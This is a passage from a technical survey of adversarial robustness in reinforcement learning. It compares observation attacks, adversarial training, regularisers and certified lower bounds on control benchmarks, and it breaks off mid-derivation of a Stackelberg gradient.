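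Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, designed an attack called PA-AD around this difference. A director, trained by reinforcement learning with the negative of the defender's reward, chooses the direction in which to push the policy's action. An actor, without any learning of its own, then uses the gradients of the defender's network to search for a false observation within the budget that pushes the action as far as possible in that direction.

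Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director combined with an exact actor is an optimal adversary. In practice, the actor only approximates the best observation, often with a single gradient step, so PA-AD has no such guarantee. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD also needs access to the defender's network.

In the game Pong, PA-AD reduced a policy's average score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible, with a budget of 0.0002 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. That is about a twentieth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so the attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the program had rescaled them. With the same number of training steps, SA-RL only reduced the score to 20. PA-AD also reduced the undefended Ant policy's return to −2,580. But it was weaker than SA-RL against the undefended HalfCheetah policy, reducing the return to −356, while SA-RL reduced it to −660.

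### When the adversary has not fully learned

PA-AD also showed how much the 2021 tests had overestimated ATLA's worst-case returns. For the version of ATLA with memory and the penalty, the next table compares the lowest returns from those tests with the returns under PA-AD. The last column is for PA-ATLA, which uses PA-AD as the adversary in alternating training.

| Robot | ATLA, 2021 tests | ATLA under PA-AD | PA-ATLA, lowest return under any attack tested |
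|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,772 | 1,232 | 1,529 |
| Walker2d | 3,239 | 1,224 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,806 | 2,576 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 3,765 | 220 | 2,986 |

The budgets were the same as before, but how well the adversary used them changed. A policy gets the same high return whether it has no serious weakness or the adversary network fails to find a damaging attack, so a tester who sees only the return can't tell which is the case. An adversary that has not fully learned also makes training less useful, because the defender gets no practice against the attacks the adversary missed.

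An optimal SA-RL adversary would do at least as much damage as any other attack with the same budget, so if a simpler attack does more, SA-RL has not found the optimum. This happened with the two-legged walker that Andam and colleagues tested.

That policy was trained with PA-ATLA. The best of 600 SA-RL attackers reduced its return to 4,701, and the best of 1,296 PA-AD attackers reduced it to 3,736. Robust Sarsa reduced it to 1,624. This attack learns action values for the defender's policy and uses them to choose each false observation, without training a policy for the adversary. So none of the nearly 1,900 adversaries trained by reinforcement learning was close to optimal.

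Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, measure a policy's exploitability as the difference between the best worst-case return that any policy can achieve and its own worst-case return. If the tester's adversary is too weak, the tester will overestimate the policy's worst-case return, and the policy will seem less exploitable than it is. They cite the difficulty of learning an optimal attack as one reason to prepare for weaker attackers too. But a real attacker may have more computing power than the tester, or a better algorithm.

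### What it costs to keep retraining the adversary

Training a defender against the true best response throughout would require training a new adversary after each of the defender's updates. If the defender trains for 2 million steps and updates its network every 2,048 steps, and each adversary also needs 2 million steps, the total is nearly 2 billion steps.

ATLA avoids this by updating the existing adversary instead of starting again. In the 2021 experiments, the adversary was updated once for each defender update. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, uses the same ratio for robots and four adversary updates per round for a car-racing game. The adversary is therefore always somewhat behind the defender, and whether the two converge is a general question about alternating gradient updates.

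Even this takes more training than ordinary PPO. Zhang and colleagues trained ATLA for 5 million steps on the three smaller robots, compared with 2 million for PPO. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that alternating methods use twice as many training steps, and that earlier versions worked only with on-policy algorithms, which need fresh data for each update. It proposes an off-policy alternative that can reuse old data.

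In Andam and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah, ATLA took 2.1 times as long to train as ordinary PPO, and PA-ATLA took 3.9 times as long. Sun and colleagues report that PA-ATLA needs fewer training steps than ATLA, but each step is slower because the actor has to search for a false observation.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* notes that training against attacks that are too weak does not produce a robust policy, while attacks that are too strong can make the task unsolvable and leave the defender with nothing to learn from. Andam and colleagues therefore increase the attack budget gradually when they collect data for the defender, but train the adversary with the full budget from the start. The original ATLA code had no such schedule.

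### How recent methods compare

ATLA and PA-ATLA now serve mainly as baselines. Researchers still use the same robots and budgets, and *RobustRLlib* includes ATLA with the penalty. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues compared both methods with the penalty alone and with their own method, Advis, which estimates worst-case returns from ordinary training runs and does not train an adversary. These are the lowest returns over all 2,328 attackers:

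| Robot | ATLA | PA-ATLA | Penalty alone | Advis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 343 | 1,934 | 3,796 | 4,111 |
| Hopper | 869 | 615 | 1,129 | 1,569 |
| Walker2d | 222 | 1,624 | 401 | 2,155 |

The comparison somewhat disadvantages ATLA. Andam and colleagues trained every method for 2 million steps using a network without memory, and they didn't combine ATLA with the penalty, although the 2021 results depended heavily on both memory and the penalty. Even so, the results give little reason to train against a learned adversary. Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three robots and took about 1.4 times as long as ordinary PPO with a similar batch size.

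### Testing with fresh adversaries

A learned adversary is still useful for testing a finished policy. The tester should freeze the policy and train new adversaries against it, because the policy has already adapted to the adversary it trained with. *UACER* (2025) and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) do this with a dedicated adversary at the end of training. During training, *UACER* measures robustness by varying conditions such as mass and friction with no adversary present. This takes less computation, but it can miss weaknesses that only a deliberate attack would find.

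Testing a policy against one newly trained adversary is rarely enough, because the adversary's success depends on settings such as the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 SA-RL adversaries against each policy and reported the most damaging one. When the policy had memory, they gave the adversary memory too. In tests by Andam and colleagues, the most damaging kind of attack and settings both varied between defences, so a tester has to tune several kinds of attack for each policy.

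The average return over all these attackers is a poor summary because a policy can do well against most of them and very badly against a few. In one comparison by Andam and colleagues, such a policy had both the highest mean and the highest median return. They recommend reporting the lowest return together with the conditional value at risk, which is the average return against a chosen percentage of attackers, taken from the worst. On Walker2d, Advis did better than the penalty when they averaged over the worst 2% or less, and worse for larger shares.

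Picking the lowest of many noisy averages introduces an error in the other direction. The ATLA policy for Hopper had a standard deviation of 802 over 50 episodes, so its average return of 1,772 has a standard error of about 113. If 200 equally strong attackers each had that much noise, the lowest average would be about 300 below the true average by chance. Rerunning the most damaging attacker on new episodes removes this bias. Andam and colleagues reduce it by using 1,000 episodes per attacker.

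Policies trained with the same settings also vary in robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies for each setting and reported the one with median robustness. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports the median of 17 runs. The median is a fair way to compare training methods, but anyone deploying a policy needs to test that specific policy.

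Training the full set of 2,328 attackers for one method on one robot takes about 1,382 CPU-hours, or about 36 CPU-minutes each, according to *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The tester can train them in parallel. A smaller search may be enough for a first check. Andam and colleagues tried up to 56 random settings for Robust Sarsa instead of all 432. The random search never found a stronger attack than the full search, but its strongest attack came closer to the full search's as the number of settings grew.

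## Bounding the worst case without training an adversary

Attacks can only give upper bounds on a policy's worst-case return. Certifying a policy requires a lower bound, a value that no attack within the budget can push the return below. An estimate of the worst case can guide training, but it may be too high or too low, so a policy with an estimated worst-case return of 4,000 may still get zero under some attack.

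### Passing intervals through the network

For attacks on observations, the first step is to work out how far a false observation can move the policy's action. Suppose a small network takes two readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs

$$a=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)-\max(0,\,x_1-x_2).$$

The true readings are 1 and 0.5, so the action is $1.5-0.5=1$. If the adversary may change each reading by up to 0.1, the first term lies between 1.3 and 1.7 and the second between 0.3 and 0.7. The action is therefore at least $1.3-0.7=0.6$ and at most $1.7-0.3=1.4$. This method is called interval bound propagation (IBP), and it works the same way through any number of layers.

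The interval is twice as wide as it needs to be. Both terms stay positive for every permitted observation, so the action is $2x_2$, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. IBP overestimates the width because it bounds the two terms separately, as if $x_1$ could be high in one and low in the other. A method called CROWN instead bounds each unit between two linear functions of the inputs, so that $x_1$ can cancel. It loses accuracy only where a unit may switch between zero and positive, because a straight line cannot match the kink there.

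| Budget per reading | True range of the action | CROWN | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 to 2.2 | −0.55 to 2.2 | −1.4 to 2.7 |

Both methods are convex relaxations. They replace the set of outputs an attack can produce with a larger set that contains it and is easier to describe. They require access to the network's weights. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports that they take a constant multiple of the computation needed to run the network once.

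If the policy picks the action with the highest computed value, the intervals show which actions an attack could trigger. For example, if the values lie between 2 and 4 for left, 3 and 5 for right, and 0 and 1 for jumping, no permitted observation can make the policy jump. This guarantee covers only one action, but the defender wants a guarantee about the return.

### Penalising changes in the action

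The simplest way to use such bounds is to train the policy to keep its actions steady. The regulariser that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020 adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}+\kappa\;\mathbb E_s\Big[\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)\Big].$$

Here $B(s)$ contains the observations the adversary may report in state $s$, $D$ measures the difference between two action distributions, and $\kappa$ sets the weight. A relaxation overestimates the maximum, while a gradient search for the worst observation may underestimate it. Andam and colleagues found that the original code for the gradient search contained an error, which later codebases had inherited.

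The justification for the penalty is a bound on how much return an attack can cost. Let $D_{TV}$ be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. The version in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) is

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})\ \le\ \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb E_s\big[D_{TV}(\pi,\pi^{\text{wc}})\big],$$

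where $J$ is the expected return, $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is the policy as it behaves under the worst attack, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. It corrects the constant in the 2020 theorem, which at $\gamma=0.9$ and $R_{\max}=1$ was 182 instead of 200.

In principle the bound gives a certificate, but a weak one. Two returns cannot differ by more than $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only if the average distance is below $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 at $\gamma=0.99$. In the two-reading example, suppose the policy draws its action from a normal distribution centred on the network's output with a standard deviation of 0.5. A budget of 0.1 can shift the centre by 0.2, which makes the distance 0.16. For a deterministic policy, any change of action makes the distance 1.

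A better proof could not shrink the constant by much. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step on a path, and after a fall loses 1 per step forever. With $\gamma=0.99$, its return is 100 if it never falls. An attack that gives it a 1% chance of falling at each step reduces the return to 0.5. For a much smaller chance $p$, the loss is about $19{,}800p$, and the bound allows $20{,}000p$. The bound must hold for this problem too, which makes it loose for most others.

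### When a smooth policy is not enough

The falling robot also shows the main weakness of the penalty, which treats a change of action as equally bad wherever it happens. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Suppose an attack can push a robot at most 0.2 metres off either route. A policy that passes one metre from the bomb is safe, but a robot that passes at 0.1 metres can be pushed into it. Both policies have the same return without an attack and incur the same penalty, so the training loss does not favour the safe one.

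A stronger penalty might reduce the deviation to less than 0.1 metres, which would protect the second policy too. But a policy has to react to small changes in position to steer around obstacles, and the penalty is zero for one that always takes the same action. Smoothness is enough only if the remaining deviation is smaller than the margin for error at every state the attack can lead to, and the penalty doesn't measure that margin.

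The problem appears under attacks that plan ahead. In the Atari game BankHeist, with attacks limited to changing each pixel's brightness by at most 3/255, a policy trained with the penalty scored 1,245 without an attack, 1,176 under a step-by-step gradient attack, and 489 under PA-AD, an attack that learns to plan.

### Learning a worst-case value function

Liang and colleagues' own method, WocaR-RL, takes later consequences into account by changing the Bellman update. Let $A(s')$ be the set of actions that some permitted false observation at $s'$ would make the policy choose. The worst-case value of an action satisfies

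$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\min_{a'\in A(s')}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

This is the Bellman equation of the state-adversarial MDP, written for action values and a deterministic policy, so repeated updates converge to the exact worst-case values.

On the path, an attack can make the robot stumble or step onto a ledge, where a second attack makes it fall. The updates start from the unattacked value of 10 everywhere. The first round lowers the ledge's value to 0 but the path's only to 9.5, because stumbling still looks like the worst outcome on the path. In the second round, stepping onto the ledge is worth $1+0.9\times0=1$, so the path's value falls to 1, which is correct.

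In practice, a relaxation supplies a set that may be larger than $A(s')$. The fixed point is then a lower bound, and one wrongly included action can make it much too low. If no false observation could make the robot fall, the worst attack would be constant stumbling, with a return of 5, but a relaxation that wrongly includes the fall would still give a bound of 1.

That lower bound requires an exact update at every state. WocaR-RL instead trains a second value network on recorded transitions, which gives an estimate. In tests, the network's output followed the trend of the returns under attack, but on a different scale. For continuous actions, WocaR-RL searches for the minimum with 50 gradient steps, which may miss the worst action. The implementation notes also mention computing the policy's range by gradient search instead of a relaxation, which can make the range too narrow.

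The policy then trains on a mixture of ordinary and worst-case values. WocaR-RL also keeps the smoothness penalty but multiplies it at each state by the gap between the best and worst action values, so that steadiness matters most near the bomb. (Andam and colleagues report that the existing code leaves this weighting out.)

In the 2022 tests, WocaR-RL's lowest returns were 4,269 on HalfCheetah, 2,390 on Hopper and 2,722 on Walker2d, about 430 to 860 higher than PA-ATLA's. In BankHeist, WocaR-RL scored 754 under PA-AD. Training on Atari took about 18 hours, compared with 35 for the plain penalty.

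Much of this robustness may have come from the penalty. When Andam and colleagues retrained WocaR-RL without it and tested the policies against their full set of attackers, the lowest returns were −89, 596 and 185. Liang and colleagues had found that on Hopper their method beat the learned-adversary methods even without the penalty, but in the retest this version did slightly worse than PA-ATLA and much worse than ATLA. The method probably does badly without the penalty because an attack can make an unsmoothed network do almost anything. The worst-case values are then low for every action, so they barely help the policy choose between actions.

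### Attacks on actions

An adversary that alters the action directly makes the calculation easier, because the set of possible actions is known without any relaxation. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, let the adversary add a disturbance $\delta$ of at most $\epsilon$ to each component of the action. Their update is

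$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q(s',a'+\delta)\Big].$$

The minimum is outside the average over $a'$, so this adversary chooses a disturbance before the policy draws its action. An adversary that intercepts the drawn action could do more damage to a randomised policy.

Nie and colleagues prove that alternating exact evaluation with exact improvement never lowers the worst-case value and converges to the optimal policy. Their practical versions add a second value network to the standard algorithms PPO and TD3, and search for the worst disturbance $\delta$ by gradient steps. If the search misses it, the estimate of the worst-case value is too high. The method needs no extra runs in the environment, but the second network and the search add computation to every update.

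They trained with disturbances between 0.1 and 0.3, tuned for each task, and used at least ten random seeds. The strongest attack they tried gave these average returns:

| Robot | PPO | PPO with random action noise | Ordinary values in place of worst-case ones | Adversary-aware PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −114 | 58 | −40 | 523 |
| Walker2d | 1,319 | 899 | 1,415 | 1,936 |
| Hopper | 1,473 | 1,773 | 1,852 | 2,575 |

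The most informative comparison is with the version in the third column of returns, which also prepares for a disturbance at the current step but assumes that the attack then stops. Looking further ahead accounts for most of the improvement on all three robots. With TD3, the method raised Ant's return under the same attack from 719 to 2,853, but HalfCheetah's only from 2,941 to 3,228, which is within the standard errors. The attack relies on a value network trained with the same update as the defence, so an adversary trained by reinforcement learning might find weaknesses that the attack and defence share.

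*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) returns to false observations but applies the update to safety costs, such as the cost of entering a hazardous area, so the worst case is a maximum. The method is meant to protect against perturbations that build up gradually, but its update lets the adversary choose freely at every step. This is conservative, because it can only overstate the cost of a gradual attack within the same limits.

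They compared TCRL with a baseline trained against an attack that maximises expected cost. These are the average safety costs in four simulated tasks:

| Task | Baseline, gradual attack | TCRL, gradual attack | Baseline, cost-maximising attack | TCRL, cost-maximising attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 25.32 | 3.84 | 8.58 | 15.56 |
| Ball-Run | 29.32 | 1.56 | 4.58 | 6.62 |
| Car-Circle | 2.80 | 2.38 | 2.74 | 7.58 |
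| Car-Run | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

TCRL incurred higher costs under the simpler attack than under the gradual one in every task, although Xu and colleagues call the gradual attack the worst case. The worst-case cost estimate helped against the gradual attack, where the costs without it were 17.54, 27.60, 4.75 and 20.52.

### Reweighting recorded runs

Advis, the 2026 method by Andam and colleagues, also does without the second value network. It uses importance sampling, which estimates how one policy would perform from runs that another policy produced, by giving more weight to the runs the first policy would have made more likely. The weight of a run is

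$$\rho=\prod_t\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data. To approximate $\pi^{\text{wc}}$, Advis takes the interval bounds on the policy's output, gives each better-than-average action the lowest probability they allow, and gives every other action the highest. This construction comes from Radial, a 2021 regulariser that uses it one step at a time.

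Suppose an attack can lower the probability of a good action from 0.9 to 0.8 and raise that of a bad one from 0.1 to 0.2. Each good action in a recorded run then multiplies the run's weight by about 0.89, and each bad one doubles it. After 100 good actions, the weight is below 0.00001, so a few runs with many bad actions can dominate the average. Advis limits this by weighting short windows instead of whole runs, capping or normalising the weights, and raising the attack budget gradually during training. However, short windows miss damage that takes longer to appear.

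Importance sampling gives unbiased or consistent estimates for a real policy, but this $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ generally isn't one. In the two-reading example, the attack can put the centre of the action distribution anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. If 0.5 and 1.5 are both good actions, Advis computes the probability of 0.5 as if the centre were 1.2 and the probability of 1.5 as if it were 0.8, although no single false observation can produce both centres.

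Advis also classifies actions by their ordinary value. If the ledge offered the robot a small bonus, stepping onto it would count as a good action, so the imagined adversary would avoid it. Reweighting can't reveal a fall that never occurred in the recorded runs.

Advis had higher worst-case returns than Radial and WocaR-RL on all three robots when Andam and colleagues trained each method by itself. One tradeoff was a lower return without an attack. On Hopper, its return was 2,600, compared with 3,555 for the plain penalty.

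### The regularisers as one constrained problem

*A Unified and Constrained View* derives a bound on $J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})$ for each of the older regularisers. For both Radial and WocaR-RL, the bound is the method's own term plus a multiple of the smoothness penalty, and the paper gives this as the reason adding the penalty to either method helps.

The explanation is reasonable for Radial, whose term measures the immediate harm from worse actions, while the penalty accounts for the effect of visiting different states. The WocaR-RL bound adds nothing to the bound for the plain penalty. By a standard identity, the first term of the WocaR-RL bound equals minus the gap $J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})$, so moving it to the left-hand side and halving gives back the bound for the plain penalty.

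The paper also replaces the fixed weight $\kappa$ with a constraint. The designer chooses the largest fraction $\eta$ of the return that an attack may cost, and training solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})\le\eta\,|J(\pi_k)| ,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the current policy. One of the bounds stands in for the gap. A multiplier on the constraint takes over the role of $\kappa$, rising while the bound exceeds the limit and falling otherwise. The resulting methods are RaC-SA, which uses the plain penalty's bound, and RaC-Radial. A third, RaC-Mono, instead requires the worst-case return not to fall from one update to the next.

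These are the lowest returns over the same 2,328 attackers, with training times for 2 million steps. Ordinary PPO took 1.18 hours.

| Method | HalfCheetah, budget 0.15 | Hopper, 0.075 | Walker2d, 0.05 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 | 2.19 |
| Radial | 4,028 | 859 | 543 | 2.40 |
| Radial with penalty | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 | 2.53 |
| WocaR-RL with penalty | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 | 2.76 |
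| Advis | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 | 1.67 |
| RaC-SA | 4,802 | 1,074 | 3,866 | 2.50 |
| RaC-Radial | 3,728 | 1,487 | 4,644 | 3.01 |
| RaC-Mono | 4,670 | 1,157 | 1,603 | 3.21 |

Combining regularisers matters more than choosing between them. On Walker2d, the penalty and WocaR-RL are each nearly useless alone, but together they keep the return above 4,400. Advis is the fastest and has the best result on Hopper, but nobody tested it with the penalty. Every method's scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the full set of attackers to choose which trained policy to report.

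The tolerance $\eta$ is not a literal limit in practice. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a policy that earns close to the maximum reward, a 20% tolerance would require an average total variation distance below 0.001. To make training practical, the implementation uses the largest reward in the current data instead of the largest possible one, rescales the gradients, and drops the terms for changes between successive policies. A proof bounds how far dropping those terms can violate the constraint. On Hopper, policies trained with a 20% tolerance lost 43% of their episode return with RaC-Radial and 53% with RaC-SA. A stricter tolerance isn't reliably safer. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial's return under one family of attacks was 888 at a 10% tolerance and 4,680 at 20%.

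### Certified lower bounds on return

Certifying a neural policy usually requires changing it. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews earlier attempts. CARRL (2020) uses interval bounds to choose the action with the highest guaranteed value at each step, but, as Liang and colleagues point out, such bounds ignore the unfamiliar states that later attacks can lead to. Newer methods certify the whole return by adding random noise to every observation before it reaches the policy.

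The noise hides small perturbations. If it is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and an attack shifts the observation by a Euclidean distance of $\epsilon$, the total variation distance between the noisy observations with and without the attack is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right)-1 ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Everything that happens afterwards depends on the noisy observation, so the distribution of returns can't shift by more than this either.

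Suppose returns lie between 0 and 100 and average 80 over 10,000 noisy runs without an attack. With $\sigma=0.2$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the distance is 0.197, so an attack can lower the average by at most 19.7. A margin for sampling error at 99% confidence takes off another 1.6, which leaves a certified return of 58.7. At $\epsilon=0.5$ the distance is 0.79 and the certificate falls to zero.

Li and colleagues get tighter bounds by choosing other distance measures and solving a convex dual problem with two variables. They also certify a risk-averse objective, which penalizes variation in the return. In Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine-maintenance problem, moderately risk-averse training usually raised the certified bounds, but too much risk aversion lowered them. The maintenance problem suggests that moderate risk aversion helps because the policy repairs the machine earlier, so a slight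 misreading of its condition is less likely to change the decision, and that too much hurts because repairing far too early wastes money.

The certificate applies only to the policy with noise added, which may earn less reward than the original policy. It also assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. Li and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for one kind of smoothing, an adversary with a fixed total budget gains nothing by spreading it over time.

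That total budget is the main obstacle to certifying the robots in the tables above. Walker2d has 17 readings and episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so changing every reading by 0.05 at every step produces a Euclidean distance of 6.5 over a full episode. With $\sigma=0.2$, the total variation distance is then practically 1, and the certificate guarantees only the lowest possible return. Increasing the noise enough to mask such an attack would also obscure most of the sensor information the policy needs to make the robot walk.

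## Gradient methods for the two nested problems

Exact methods need a table of states, so training with neural networks usually improves the defender and the adversary by small gradient steps. Each party's gradient is calculated as if the other were fixed. Since both keep changing, they can keep reacting to each other without ever converging.

The three-state example shows this. Let $x$ be the defender's probability of playing $a_1$ minus 1/2, and let $y$ be the adversary's $p$ minus 1/2. The return is then $2.37+9.47\,xy$, and the saddle point is $x=y=0$, where the defender chooses its two actions with equal probability. Without the constants, this is the game $f(x,y)=xy$, in which the defender tries to raise $f$ and the adversary to lower it.

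### Steps that spiral outwards

In simultaneous gradient descent-ascent with step size $\eta$, both parties move at once:

$$x'=x+\eta y,\qquad y'=y-\eta x .$$

Squaring and adding makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

The pair therefore moves away from the saddle point at every step. At $\eta=0.1$, a full turn around the saddle point takes about 63 steps and increases the pair's distance from it by 37%. A smaller $\eta$ slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it. In the three-state example, $x$ and $y$ must stay between −1/2 and 1/2, so the spiral stops growing at these limits and the two parties keep circling. This is a gradual version of the cycle that comes from retraining each party in turn.

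If the parties alternate, the adversary responds to the new $x$ instead of the old one. The quantity $x^2+y^2+\eta xy$ then stays constant, so the pair stays bounded but does not converge. Its average position, however, approaches the saddle point. Each step adds $\eta y$ to $x$, so the sum of the $y$ values is the total change in $x$ divided by $\eta$. That sum stays bounded, so the average of $y$ shrinks to zero. Averaging is useful here because $x$ is a probability, but averaging the weights of two neural networks can produce a policy worse than either.

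Letting the adversary learn faster doesn't help in this game. Because $f$ is linear in $y$, the adversary's best response jumps from one extreme to the other when $x$ changes sign. With a penalty of $\tfrac12y^2$ in the adversary's objective, the best response becomes $y=-x$, which changes smoothly, and every method converges. The table gives the long-run change in distance per step at $\eta=0.1$, without limits on $x$ and $y$.

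| Method | $xy$ | $xy+\tfrac12y^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | Grows 0.5% | Shrinks 4.6% |
| Alternating steps | No trend | Shrinks 5.1% |
| Simultaneous, adversary's steps ten times longer | Grows 4.9% | Shrinks 11.3% |
| Double loop | No best response exists | Shrinks 10% |

A double loop solves the inner problem, at least approximately, before each step of the defender. It also works without the penalty if $y$ is bounded. When $x$ is positive, the adversary plays −1/2 and the defender moves down by $\eta/2$. When $x$ is negative, the adversary plays 1/2 and the defender moves up by $\eta/2$. With $\eta=0.1$, $x$ ends up within 0.05 of zero, which guarantees the defender a return of at least 2.13 out of a possible 2.37. The defender climbs the worst-case objective because it takes only a small step against each best response. Fully retraining both parties would have led to cycling.

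The inner problem can be solved roughly at first. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) reduces the allowed inner error by a factor of $\gamma$ each round, much as partial policy iteration tightens its tolerance. When the adversary is a neural network, even a rough solution requires many simulated runs per outer step, so most practical methods return to alternating updates.

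### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) introduced RARL, the founding example for neural policies, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They reasoned that a simulator's errors act like extra forces. For instance, unexpected friction is a force at the points of contact that opposes the motion. A policy that withstands well-chosen forces should therefore cope with the wrong friction or mass, without the designer having to list every parameter that might be wrong.

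In RARL, the adversary is a second network that receives the same state as the defender and acts at the same time, applying limited force to chosen parts of the robot. Its reward is the negative of the defender's. The two networks train in turn, as in the later ATLA, and each turn in RARL can last several updates. Both networks had two hidden layers of 64 units and were trained with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO that limits how far one update can change a policy.

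Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. These are the returns of the best policy for each method, with no adversary present:

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Centre of the pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
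| Hopper | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Ordinary training scored slightly higher on Swimmer and Hopper, although RARL had the higher average over all 50 runs on all four harder tasks. Training against an adversary thus barely reduced performance in undisturbed conditions, and often improved it.

Pinto and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the frozen policies, and RARL's policies withstood them better than ordinary ones, as expected, since they had trained against the same kind of push. The tests with altered physics are more convincing, because no policy had trained with a different mass or friction. As the robot's mass or the friction moved away from its training value, returns dropped sharply for ordinary policies and less for RARL policies. But the ordinary policies had trained with no disturbance, so the experiments don't show how much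 of the gain random pushes would have produced.

The adversaries learned sensible tactics. When the pendulum's cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of motion. The defender then had to speed up further, at the risk of running out of track. A push the other way would have been less effective, because the defender could have recovered by slowing down.

### How the training becomes unstable

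Pinto and colleagues warned that very strong forces make learning unstable, and later work found that this problem is common. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), RARL's adversary can converge faster than the defender, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances.

In an example from *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the defender drives a car that must merge from a ramp onto a highway, and the adversary controls how aggressively another car accelerates. With three adversary updates per defender update, the adversary learned within about 20 iterations to block the lane before the defender could enter it. The defender's reward fell to the lowest possible value and stayed there, and its final policy was to drive into the end of the ramp.

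They also point to earlier work that found instability in linear-quadratic systems, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and the actions, and costs are quadratic. A one-dimensional case shows how this can happen. Suppose the defender wants to keep a number $s$ near zero. Its controller and the adversary's push $w$ together produce the next state $ks+w$, and the adversary gains $s^2-4w^2$ per step. A steady push holds the state at $w/(1-k)$, so the adversary's gain per step is

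$$w^2\left[\frac{1}{(1-k)^2}-4\right].$$

With a weak controller, $k=0.9$, this is $96w^2$, which grows without bound as the adversary pushes harder, so the inner problem has no solution. At $k=0.4$ the bracket is negative, so the adversary does best not to push. A defender that starts with the weak controller may therefore face a disturbance that keeps growing, even though a good controller exists. RARL's limit on force would stop the growth, but the defender would still train against a disturbance at that limit.

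Even where the inner problem has a solution, a small change in the attacker's strategy can require a large change in the defender's, as Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) observe in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*. They make the defender the leader of a Stackelberg game, so that its updates account for the attacker's reaction.

Another remedy is to remove the second player. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) associates explicit adversaries with oscillation and with robustness to only a narrow range of disturbances. Its method assumes a KL uncertainty set, whose worst case depends on a single number per state and action. A network predicts that number, and PPO trains the policy on the resulting worst-case values. If the values of the next states are correct, a poor prediction underestimates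 the worst-case value. The method needs several possible next states to compare. A deterministic simulator supplies only one, so the method draws them from simulators with different physical parameters.

### Deriving the Stackelberg gradient

Let $\theta$ be the defender's weights and $\psi$ the adversary's, and let the adversary maximise its own return $U(\theta,\psi)$. At an interior best response $\psi^*(\theta)$, the adversary's gradient is zero:

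$$\nabla_\psi U(\theta,\psi^*(\theta))=0 .$$

This holds for every $\theta$, so differentiating it with respect to $\theta$ also gives zero:

$$\nabla^2_{\psi\theta}U+\nabla^2_{\psi\psi}U\,\frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta}=-\left(\nabla^2_{\psi\psi}U\right)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\psi\theta}U .$$

This is implicit differentiation. It shows how the best response shifts when the defender changes, without solving the inner problem again. By the chain rule, the defender's full derivative is

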